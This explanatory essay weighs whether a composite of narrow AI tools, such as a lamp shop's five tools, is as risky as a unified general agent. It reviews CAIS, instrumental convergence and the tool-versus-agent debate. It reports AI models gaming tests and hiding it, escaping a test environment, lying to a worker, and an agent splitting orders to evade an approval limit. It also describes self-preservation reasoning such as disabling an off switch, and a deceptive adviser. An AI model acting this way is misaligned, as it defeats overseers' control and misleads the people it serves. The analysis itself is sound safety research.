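# Is a Large Collection of Narrow AI Tools as Risky as a General Intelligence?

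## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform nearly all the cognitive tasks people can. Writers on AI safety have mostly pictured it as a single program, built by one company, that can both write software and plan a drug trial. Researchers also developed most safety methods with one powerful entity in mind, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues observed in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025).

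Developers could also reach the same abilities by building many AI systems that each do one job and then joining them. If the systems cover enough jobs, and something passes work between them, the whole might do everything the single system would have done. It is harder to say whether it would be as dangerous. People worry most that a general system might pursue goals nobody gave it and resist correction. A program that forecasts demand for lamps has no real goals, and it is not obvious what changes when an engineer connects a thousand such programs.

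### One shop, five tools

Suppose a small online lamp shop uses five AI tools. A forecasting tool uses past sales and the calendar to predict how many of each lamp the shop will sell next month. A pricing tool calculates each lamp's price from that forecast, the lamp's cost and competitors' prices. An advertising tool writes copy from product details. A stock-ordering tool compares the forecast with the warehouse count and places an order with a supplier. A payment tool charges customers' cards and pays suppliers' invoices.

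These are tools in the strict sense that each returns an output when called and does nothing further by itself. The payment tool moves real money and could do serious damage, but it acts only when something gives it an amount and an account. When joined, the five form a composite system, which is any set of AI components that work together.

Here, "narrow" refers to the job a component does, however broad its knowledge. The advertising tool may well run on a large language model whose training text included chemistry books. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives translation as an example. Knowledge of history, psychology and engineering makes a translator better, but it still only turns one text into another.

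Drexler calls such a component a service, a term that covers all five of the shop's tools. His 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence* describes services as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The Alignment Forum's short reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts services with an AI that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

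Some services are also agents. An agent chooses a series of actions in pursuit of an objective and adjusts them to what it observes. Drexler counts self-driving cars as agents. If the ordering tool spent a week negotiating with suppliers on a fixed budget, it would be an agent, but it would still be a service because the job has limits and an end.

### Three ways to join them

Running a shop with five narrow AI tools requires something to choose which tool to call, what inputs to give it, and what to do with its output. That part of the system is called the orchestrator, and it can be a person, a script or a language model.

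In the owner-run shop, the owner calls each tool and judges what to pass on to the next. For example, the owner sees a high forecast for desk lamps, remembers that a school bought forty last year and will not do so again, and lowers the number before giving it to the pricing tool.

In the scripted shop, a program runs at two each morning. It calls the forecast, feeds the result to pricing, sends the price to advertising, places the stock order and pays the invoices, always in that order. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this a workflow because the path through the tools is set by code written beforehand. The script doesn't correct for the school's forty lamps. If the supplier has run out, the script does whatever the programmer wrote for that case, or fails if the programmer wrote nothing.

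In the model-run shop, the owner types "keep the shop profitable until the end of December" and a language model chooses each tool call. A language model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into calls to tools, feeds the results back to the model, stores a record of what has happened and repeats the process. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle as planning, acting and observing. Anthropic describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. When the supplier runs out of desk lamps, the model can use the same five tools to try another supplier, raise the price to slow sales, or move the advertising to floor lamps. It is goal-directed, meaning that it keeps working towards an outcome and tries another method when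 one fails.

People already run shops like this. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's offices. It had tools to track stock, keep customer records, research suppliers and create payment links. Anthropic withheld the payment interface so that the model had to check with a person before buying anything. The shop lost money at first, but newer models and better tools largely eliminated weeks with a negative margin.

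*AutoVend* (2026), a simulated test, hands over more of the business. It gives a model 20 vending machines, 40,000 in cash, a catalogue of 1,372 products and 180 days to maximize net assets. Each day, the model receives an observation and may call tools before ending the day.

Ordinary commerce has a more cautious version. *Amazon's new plugin lets sellers manage their entire e-commerce business with AI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that American sellers can now connect Claude or Amazon's own assistant to their accounts to check stock, adjust prices and update listings, and that the seller approves each action first. This arrangement falls between the owner-run and the model-run shop. Where it falls probably depends on how carefully sellers read each request when they receive many in a day.

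### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Someone who calls a collection of tools equivalent to a general intelligence might mean that it can do whatever a general intelligence can do, that it behaves like a single agent, or that it creates the same risks. It is easy to establish the claim about ability and then assume that the other two follow.

Ability is the easiest to picture. The lamp shop's set of tools is nowhere near general, but its owner could keep adding tools for bookkeeping, contracts, product design and chemistry until nearly every kind of desk work had one. A set can also do things that none of its members can. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report, for which one agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs the trend analysis in code, and an orchestrating agent writes up the result.

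A collection of tools that covers a list of known tasks is still not general, because new kinds of work keep appearing. Drexler answers that developing new services is itself a service that AI can supply. Including people raises a separate problem, because an owner with good tools can do anything a person can do, which makes any collection that includes its owner trivially general. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this problem and consider how much the people in the system do. They would still count the whole system as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and delegate only narrow jobs to human experts.

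If the collection passes that test, the next question is whether it behaves like a unified agent, meaning one AI system with general abilities that pursues one set of objectives over an open-ended period. The owner-run and model-run shops have the same five tools, and a patient enough owner could get the same month's trading out of either. But in the model-run shop a piece of software pursues a profit from one week to the next, while in the owner-run shop only the owner does.

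The scripted shop complicates this a little, because a script handles unforeseen situations badly. A designer who wants generality without human involvement therefore has a reason to put a model in charge. Ability and agency would then occur together in practice. But this is a claim about what people will find worth building, so it needs evidence beyond the abilities of the tools.

A system that contains agents may still not act as a single agent. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with one agent that manages inventory so that products never sell out and another that tries to keep cash from getting tied up in unsold stock. The inventory agent builds up three months of buffer stock, and the cash agent delays the orders. The inventory agent then marks everything "critical", the cash agent requires the finance chief to approve any order above $10,000, and the inventory agent starts splitting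 its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company ends up with too little of some products and too much of others. Although both agents are goal-directed, no single set of objectives describes what the company's system is doing.

That case is invented, but Anthropic saw a milder version in its real shop. It gave Claudius a "CEO", a second agent meant to set targets and impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused much of this. The system had a chain of command and a stated profit goal, but it did not consistently pursue profit.

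### Four kinds of risk

Whether the collection is as risky depends on which risk one has in mind. Four kinds matter here:

- **Misuse:** a person directs the system to do harm, as when a thief runs stolen cards through the payment tool.
- **Accident:** the system causes harm through error, as when a bad forecast leads it to order ten times too many lamps.
- **Loss of control:** a system pursues ends of its own and people cannot correct or stop it, as if the shop's model opened new accounts after the owner had closed the old ones.
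- **Harm from interaction:** many systems produce a bad result together although no single one is at fault, as when rival shops' pricing tools keep reacting to one another and drive prices up.

The list is close to the one in Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, another Google DeepMind paper, which lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. But their "misalignment" is much broader than loss of control. It covers any case in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, including giving a persuasive answer that it knows to be wrong. Shah and colleagues also warn that the areas overlap and leave some things out.

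Software doesn't need agency to be misused. The arrangement in which the owner runs the tools would suit a thief, and more capable tools would let the thief do more.

Accidents can happen in any of the three shops, but the arrangement affects who might catch them. In another hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books the trucks. A script would also have passed the number along, while an owner who knew the trade might have caught the error. Anthropic had a real near miss of a different kind when an employee proposed that its shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of January onions. Claudius and its CEO were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that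 a 1958 American law bans this kind of contract. Nothing in the episode suggests a hidden aim. The models apparently did not know about the law or did not think of it.

Interaction between AI agents can do harm even inside one company. Reid and colleagues describe a forecast of a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. The ordering agent buys heavily, assuming prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent uses the same forecast to raise them by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the stock arrives. An engineer could presumably fix this by making the ordering agent wait for the new price. Shah and colleagues reserve "structural" for harder cases, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

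Loss of control is different because it requires something in the system that keeps steering towards a goal. The scripted shop has no such component, however good its tools are, while the model-run shop at least has the ingredients for one. A December deadline and a fixed budget keep the model-run shop within the bounds that define a service, but an owner could remove both and leave only the instruction to make money. Drexler thinks services can be safe, but he describes this same case, a learning system released on the internet to maximize money with no checks in place, as a nasty one.

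The discussion so far identifies the kinds of risk but gives little indication of their size. At worst, a lamp shop can ruin its owner and annoy some customers, while Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm on the scale of humanity. A collection with general abilities could greatly increase any of the four kinds of risk, including the three that do not depend on it acting like a single agent.

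There are three main positions on where this leads. The unified-agent view is that sufficiently powerful AI, however people assemble it, will come to act as one agent with one set of objectives and will pose the dangers of such an agent. Drexler holds that a pool of bounded services, including the service of developing new ones, can provide general intelligence without a unified agent, though with ample risks of its own. His model is called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the first general intelligence may be a network of agents, none of them general by itself, and that people may not immediately recognize it. They call this patchwork AGI.

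## The case that powerful AI will be a unified agent

People who hold the unified-agent view make two claims. The first is that an agent with almost any lasting goal has reasons to protect itself and gather resources, so it can be dangerous even if nobody gave it a dangerous goal. The second is that powerful AI will end up as such an agent even if its developers set out to build something tamer. The first claim alone gives no reason to fear a lamp shop's pricing tool, which has no lasting goal. On this view, a collection of tools becomes worrying because people will sooner or later put a system with a lasting goal in charge of it.

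### A chess robot and its off switch

The reasoning about goals comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who presented a paper called "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008. His example in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a chess-playing robot. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks or theorem provers.

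If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess. The robot therefore gives a very low rank to any action that allows this, and it picks actions that prevent it, even if it has no fear of death. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood the logic easily and could explain it to friends.

The robot also has a reason to rewrite its own software, because better software would improve its play for the rest of its existence. It has a reason to protect its goal, because if the goal changed, it would spend its time on something other than chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out that it could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Copies of itself in several places would make the loss of any one copy less serious. A designer could forbid all this, but Omohundro expects a clever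 enough system to try to get around the prohibition, perhaps by building a second program to do what it is forbidden to do itself.

Omohundro also thought such systems would become more unified over time. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep paying to travel in circles without ending up better off. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Omohundro also had collectives in mind, since a whole often behaves irrationally when its individually sensible parts conflict. The retailer whose inventory agent and cash agent conflicted over purchase orders is an example. If he is right, a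 powerful enough version of that company's system would detect the waste and settle on one set of objectives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some things raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists continued existence, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

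Bostrom pairs this with his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent clever enough to run an economy could still care only about the digits of pi. So people couldn't rely on its intelligence to make it kind, and instrumental convergence would give it reasons to take resources they need.

### What the reasoning assumes

Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". The agent must also be able to work out that being shut down would interfere with that goal, and have a practical way to prevent the shutdown.

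The model-run lamp shop meets the condition about time because it has a December deadline. If the owner switches the model off in November, it can't contribute to December's profits, so until January it has the kind of reason to stay on that Bostrom describes. The forecasting tool never has such a reason, because it returns a number and isn't pursuing a goal that switching it off would hinder.

Bostrom doubts that modest goals are safe. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check, again and again, that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximizes its expected success will keep checking as long as it loses nothing that matters to it and no other action scores higher. An article in Scientific American makes a similar point with a robot whose only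 instruction is to fetch coffee, and which has an incentive to disable its own off switch to make sure the coffee arrives. An agent can thus put unlimited effort into a small goal, which is why Drexler limits a service's time and resources as well as its task.

Language models have mostly not behaved like this when people give them simple instructions. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) discussed a common example in this literature, the enchanted broom that floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. The commenter expected that a robot running on a language model would fill the cauldron, leave the room dry and stop if asked, much as ChatGPT already brought common sense to most requests. Another participant credited training on human text, from which a model learns that "fill the cauldron" asks only for enough water. Such common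 sense is decent evidence that future machines won't take every instruction disastrously literally, but it is weaker evidence against a system that understands the instruction and pursues something else.

Bostrom's most alarming conclusion is that an agent would keep acquiring resources across the reachable universe, but it applies to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and needs very few resources to expand. He says that expansion may often not be worth the effort for weaker agents, and that competitors complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. He also sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs, since it loses little by keeping them if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them. So the lamp shop's model might have a reason to keep its supplier account open without having any reason to take over the supplier.

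### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Omohundro had included goals in his definition of an intelligent system, and in 2012 Holden Karnofsky objected to that. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a small organization that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He thought its researchers simply assumed that a general intelligence would be an agent.

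His counterexample, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces, was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore the advice. In Karnofsky's general description, software calculates which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed data set. A tool then reports that action to a person, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, so he thought a tool should be the default picture of a general intelligence. He saw no reason to expect such a system to deceive anyone, because its instructions are to display its conclusions clearly and it has no wider aim that deception would serve.

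Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. If the tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting it and leave the decision to people. If developers want the tool to improve itself, they can run the process for a set number of rounds and take out a new tool at the end. He also considered that people might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He thought the remedy was security against reckless people, and he doubted that anyone so reckless would use the institute's theories of safe goals.

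Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered him in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He thought the word "report" hid most of the difficulty. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, it relied on a search tree of billions of possible continuations, which wouldn't help a person understand why the move was good. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but in 2012 no biologist could have confirmed that the protein would fold as predicted.

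The designer could respond by requiring plans that people understand. But then the software has to choose its explanations by their effect on the reader, and Yudkowsky borrowed an example of the danger. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The software replies that the disease will soon kill the patient, who despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction was accurate. If the designer scores only the final outcome, not accuracy, the software may tell the patient something false because believing it leads to a better result.

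Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking the user for approval, and argued that people notice the programs that consult them and forget about the rest. He accepted that a planning tool might be the best design, but insisted that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because both need a model of the world and a way to search through plans.

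Karnofsky was right that a conclusion about goal-seekers doesn't automatically apply to software without goals, and Yudkowsky was right that advice from a very capable planner could do great harm. But the patient's software went wrong because its score depended on the reader's reactions. The shop's pricing tool scores prices only by expected profit, not by what the owner believes, so misleading the owner wouldn't improve a price's score. Even the dangerous adviser does nothing more once the owner stops consulting it. To argue that such tools would lead to loss of control, proponents of the unified-agent view need to explain why they wouldn't remain tools.

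Karnofsky had also suspected that AI experts had good reasons for being unworried, and he thought the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for one of them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, he explained that getting to know the field had changed his view. This removes an appeal to expert opinion but does not affect the argument about Google Maps.

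### How the owner leaves the loop

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents in competition, partly because people are slow.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a person's approval takes up a share *h* of the total time, then no improvement to the software can make the whole process more than 1/*h* times faster. Better software can at most double the speed of a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay. Suppose the lamp shop's model needs one minute to prepare a decision and the owner needs nine to approve it. Removing the approval would make the process ten times faster. If a new model prepares the decision in six seconds, removing the approval would make the process 91 times faster. So the faster the AI becomes, the more speed the owner gives up by requiring approval.

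People might accept the delay if their approval prevented errors, but Gwern thinks this benefit shrinks too. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked among moves that the program suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including misclicks, and people's role shrank to preparing openings. An overseer in that position is likely to approve whatever the program suggests. Chess favors Gwern's argument, though, because everyone agrees on who won. A shopkeeper who remembers that the school won't be buying another forty lamps can still contribute useful information.

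In *Comments on CAIS*, a response to Drexler's model, Richard Ngo considers how the same pressure would affect chief executives. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI service's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Ngo then expects the company to merge its narrow systems into one that makes the decisions and takes the actions, and perhaps to give that system an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". This is the clearest way a collection of tools would become a unified agent, and it requires no scientific discovery or loss of control over a training run. Drexler agreed with Ngo that the outcome would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

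Removing human approvals and removing a system's other limits are separate decisions. A company can stop requiring a person to approve each step and still keep a deadline, a budget and a list of things the system may not touch. Competition puts strong pressure on companies to drop the approvals, because each one takes time. It is less clear how much they gain by also dropping the deadline. Ngo suspects that whatever coordinates a large set of services would need to run for very long periods to carry out complex plans. If so, companies might drop the deadline too.

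### Learning by acting

Gwern's more ambitious claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from.

Suppose every customer will pay the same unknown maximum for a desk lamp, somewhere between nothing and $100. A tool that studies past sales can locate that limit precisely only if the shop once charged prices near it. If past prices were scattered at random, finding the limit to within a fraction ε of the range takes on the order of 1/ε sales. A system that can set prices tries $50, then $75 or $25 depending on whether the lamp sells, and keeps halving the remaining range. It needs about log₂(1/ε) trials. Finding the limit to within ten cents (ε = 0.001) therefore takes roughly a thousand past sales or ten experiments. Gwern cites a theoretical saving of this size for a toy problem. Real customers differ, so a real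 shop would save less.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a more impressive example. It first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves of human players. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human records. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent need never be worse than a tool. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, so it can match a tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn which situation it is in.

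But Gwern counts many things as actions. They range from experiments in the outside world to attention, the mechanism by which a neural network puts more weight on some parts of its input than on others. Every leading language model uses attention, but a translation service that uses it still only turns one text into another. In between are choosing which examples to train on and deciding how long to work on a hard question. These choices make a system more capable without giving it any influence over the shop. Even the pricing experiment, which does affect customers, ends after ten trials. The argument shows that choosing helps a system learn, but it falls well short of showing that the best learner will have a lasting goal in the world.

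Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, has replied to Gwern. He accepts that people will build useful agents and that a person need not approve everything, but he disagrees about where the intelligence comes from. He argues that training a model to predict a fixed body of data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into ability. He compares the resulting model to a forklift because it does heavy work without being an agent. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, went into this predictor, and a light layer on top turned it into a chatbot.

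Barak's figure describes a model from 2022. Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for what works, but today's language models are still built on a predictor. This is compatible with Gwern's essay, which calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. If so much ability can come from prediction alone, that is good news for anyone who wants to use capable AI as a tool. It is less reassuring about composite systems, because if a thin layer is enough to turn a predictor into a chatbot, a scaffold and an instruction may be enough to turn it into a shop manager. Gwern had already been struck by how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate an agent.

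### Plans and persistence

A planning tool might also recommend that it be turned into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner has, which include the tool itself. If the tool is very capable, the most effective plan for almost any goal will be to turn it into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the tool, the better this plan becomes. This step might not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be a complicated scheme that has this side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool so often that they end up carrying out whatever it proposes.

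Commenters objected that people can ask for something finite. A tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would disobey if it created an agent that never stops. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. Both points are correct, but Armstrong's argument applies only to a planner general enough to consider itself as a means. A demand forecaster can't recommend that it be given more control. A general model could, and its advice might be as ordinary as "let me place the orders directly". An owner tired of clicking "approve" may well agree. This is then Gwern's argument about delay, except that the tool itself recommends removing the approval step.

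Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the change is unavoidable for long-horizon tasks. Nate Soares is a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. He uses "wanting" only to describe behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

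Soares argues that long tasks require this behaviour. Nobody can write a complete plan for a large engineering project, because suppliers fail and measurements come out wrong. A system that switched to a new target at every setback would never finish, so one that finishes must keep returning to the same target, which is what Soares means by wanting. In the lamp shop example, the ability to find another supplier when the first runs out is the same thing as the tendency to keep steering towards profit.

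He also claims, while admitting that he offers even less support for this, that a system may end up with a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they came to want things like good food, warmth and admiration, and then invented birth control. If an AI had similarly mismatched targets and was very good at getting around obstacles, people trying to shut it down would be another obstacle.

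The part about persistence has some experimental support. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) tested whether simple measures of qualities such as persistence and adaptability could predict how well AI agents did on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. The results are preliminary, but they fit the idea that coping with surprises is a large part of finishing long jobs. The experiment did not test whether an agent would keep working on a job after its user had called it off.

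Critics of Soares focused on that gap. A model that gives good strategies for any outcome a user names, and revises them when something goes wrong, could complete a long project. It would plan just as well for a different outcome if the user named one. Such a system wants things in Soares's sense, but people can change what it wants by changing the prompt, and the danger comes from wants that people can't change. One critic pointed to chess programs, which plan superbly but do nothing if their opponent tips over the board. Omohundro's robot would fight back because he gave it a goal about the physical world, while an actual chess program deals only with positions on the board.

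A later review of Soares's post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, described his main point as obvious and his pessimism as unsupported. An AI might pursue a long project while also strongly valuing honesty and accepting correction, as some people do, and those values might prevail when they conflict with the project. Reasoning about long tasks can't establish whether developers can reliably train such a system.

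### What the market has settled

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, has little in common with the 2012 exchange, when Karnofsky could assume that programmers would decide whether to write "report" or "execute". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers now grow their models through training and can't make one docile just by wanting it to be. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and users complained that it hid the cheating in other files. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep software out.

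These cases count against the expectation that AI will stay within its instructions. In all three, however, the model was still trying to complete a job it had been given, using methods nobody had approved. The cases are good evidence that training for results produces initiative and corner-cutting, but weak evidence that it produces a goal that persists after the job ends.

Gwern's side has largely won the commercial argument. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google built much of their 2025 conferences around agents. The 2023 retrospective on the tool-agent debate credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the generative AI boom, but judged that Gwern's prediction was winning because developers were turning those models into agents as fast as they could. By 2026 agents had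 reached ordinary shopkeepers through products like Amazon's seller plugin. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so if they don't want things, Soares can no longer explain this by saying they can't do long tasks.

Customers have mostly bought agents for particular jobs. Amazon's sellers still approve each action, and even the simulated vending business in *AutoVend* closes after 180 days. A company that pays for an agent to repair its software wants it to keep going until the software works and then stop, since every further hour costs money. Such agents are useful without open-ended goals. Their popularity also doesn't show that general ability will be concentrated in one system, because a customer can just as easily use several.

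An agent could still acquire an open-ended goal in two ways. Its owner could supply one, as Ngo fears, and today's products make that as easy as typing a sentence. Or training could produce one that nobody asked for. The incidents of 2026, when agents under test broke into real companies' systems, are more direct evidence about that second possibility than sales are. Sales are a poor guide because, by Bostrom's reasoning, an agent with a lasting goal of its own would have good reason to cooperate for as long as cooperation served that goal, and its customers would be just as satisfied in the meantime.

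## The case that general ability can come as services

Drexler's 2019 report argues that people can get general intelligence without building an agent that has a lasting, open-ended goal. He accepts that such an agent would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. He had been circulating most of the report's forty short chapters as shared documents since 2016.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo sees a parallel with the nanotechnology work Drexler was already known for. Drexler had argued for manufacturing with atomic precision and against relying on tiny machines that copy themselves. Similarly, he wants the products of advanced AI without the autonomous agent that other people thought would have to make them.

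### Faster research without a self-improving agent

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly pictured a single agent rewriting its own software, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Drexler argues that the explosion doesn't require such an agent. If AI can gradually automate every human task, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can gradually automate AI research, with each advance speeding up the work that leads to the next.

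Designing a training algorithm, writing a benchmark, searching for a better neural network and laying out a chip are different jobs. None of them requires the ability to do everything, so no single system has to do them all. By 2017 researchers had already used reinforcement learning to find better training algorithms and network designs, although people still had to define what the software searched through. Drexler expected people to move from the technical work to describing what they wanted and judging the results.

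The lamp shop's forecasting tool could improve this way. A separate development service gathers sales records from a thousand shops, trains a new version, tests it on last year's Christmas season and sends it out to replace the old one. If another service discovers a better training method, the next version benefits from that too. Forecasts get better at an increasing rate, even though the shop's tool never changes its own code and no other part of the process improves itself.

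Drexler also argues that a system would have to be very good at developing AI before it could improve itself enough to threaten the world. Its makers could use that ability in their ordinary research, where they can inspect the intermediate results, and he sees no compelling reason for them to close it off inside an agent. He doesn't think close supervision has to slow basic research either. A better algorithm does nothing in the world until someone builds an application with it, so people can concentrate their supervision on the applications.

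This is a good argument that rapid progress doesn't need a self-improving agent. It doesn't show that the progress will be gentle, and Drexler warns that failures, abuse and economic disruption could arrive sooner than people expect. A laboratory could also still hand its research to agents if they turn out to be the cheapest researchers. Under Drexler's definition, an agent with a fixed research assignment would still be a service.

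### Learning and competence

"Intelligent" can describe an ability to learn, as in a child, or competence, as in an expert. Drexler points out that the two go together in people but are easy to separate in software. Even an engineer who could no longer form new memories might solve a hard problem. AI systems often work without learning in a similar way. Developers train a model, freeze its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and release it as a stable piece of software. A system that learned from rewards no longer receives them once it is in use.

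This helps safety because developers can test a frozen model and know that customers are running the same one. It also blocks one step in Omohundro's reasoning, since the model has no routine way to rewrite itself for better performance.

A frozen model can still be part of a changing system. The model-run lamp shop stores a record of events, so in November the model acts on notes it made in October. If it wrongly noted that a supplier had agreed to wait for payment, the shop will behave differently although the model is the same. Drexler answers that designers can decide what a component remembers between tasks and can restart it from a saved state. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he accepts that lasting memory and accumulated skills are valuable for long and complex work, and denies only that they require a lasting self with a drive to preserve itself. He may be right, but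 lasting memory still makes testing harder, because the tester has to consider the model together with anything it might have written down.

### Why an agent would add little

Drexler then asks why anyone would want a general agent. Customers value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job needs every ability. A supplier of services is general if it can provide new services on request.

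Suppose the lamp shop's owner wants a tool that designs lampshades. One service gathers the owner's requirements for materials and prices and turns them into a specification. Others generate possible designs for the tool, write its code, and test it against shades the shop already sells. After the release, another service collects complaints and prepares an upgrade. None of these services needs to be able to run the shop.

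For this reason, Drexler treats the "C" (comprehensive) in CAIS as equivalent to the "G" (general) in AGI. He thinks anyone who says an agent could provide something that comprehensive services could not has either misunderstood the model or concluded that it won't work. The pool of services can include one that coordinates the rest behind a single interface, and a customer might then be unable to tell the combined system from a well-behaved general agent.

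Calling the services "comprehensive" settles little by itself. If the word means they can do everything an agent can, the agent adds no abilities, but it might still be cheaper, faster or simpler. Drexler therefore also needs his claim that the agent would be harder to build. An agent that develops its own new abilities has to contain a whole research operation as well as everything the operation produces, and he sees little benefit in putting all of that into one system.

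He adds that separate parts are easier to check. Developers can test a vision component alone, compare rival designs, or have one system look for flaws in another's proposal. Tests of a component inside an agent are harder to interpret because an agent with its own goals may have reasons to mislead the tester.

### Bounded goals

Writers on AI risk usually cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as a warning that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal. Drexler finds the thesis reassuring because it also allows such a system to have the goal of translating one sentence or setting tomorrow's lamp prices. Pursuing Bostrom's convergent subgoals would waste effort on tasks like these. Developers who train a service to be fast and inexpensive to run will tend to remove that waste, leaving its components no spare time to plan for anything beyond the task.

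An agent with a small goal can still use unlimited resources, as Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips showed. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that an agent pursuing the best possible game of chess could convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. A bounded version of the task would be to find the best move one computer can in three minutes.

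Some jobs don't seem to have an end. The lamp shop's owner, for example, may want it to prosper for decades. Drexler would divide the work so that no component has that goal. Each component would do a job that ends, such as asking the owner what to change, choosing a tool, checking its results, or replacing it when a better one appears. The services can repeat these jobs for decades while the owner keeps the lasting goal.

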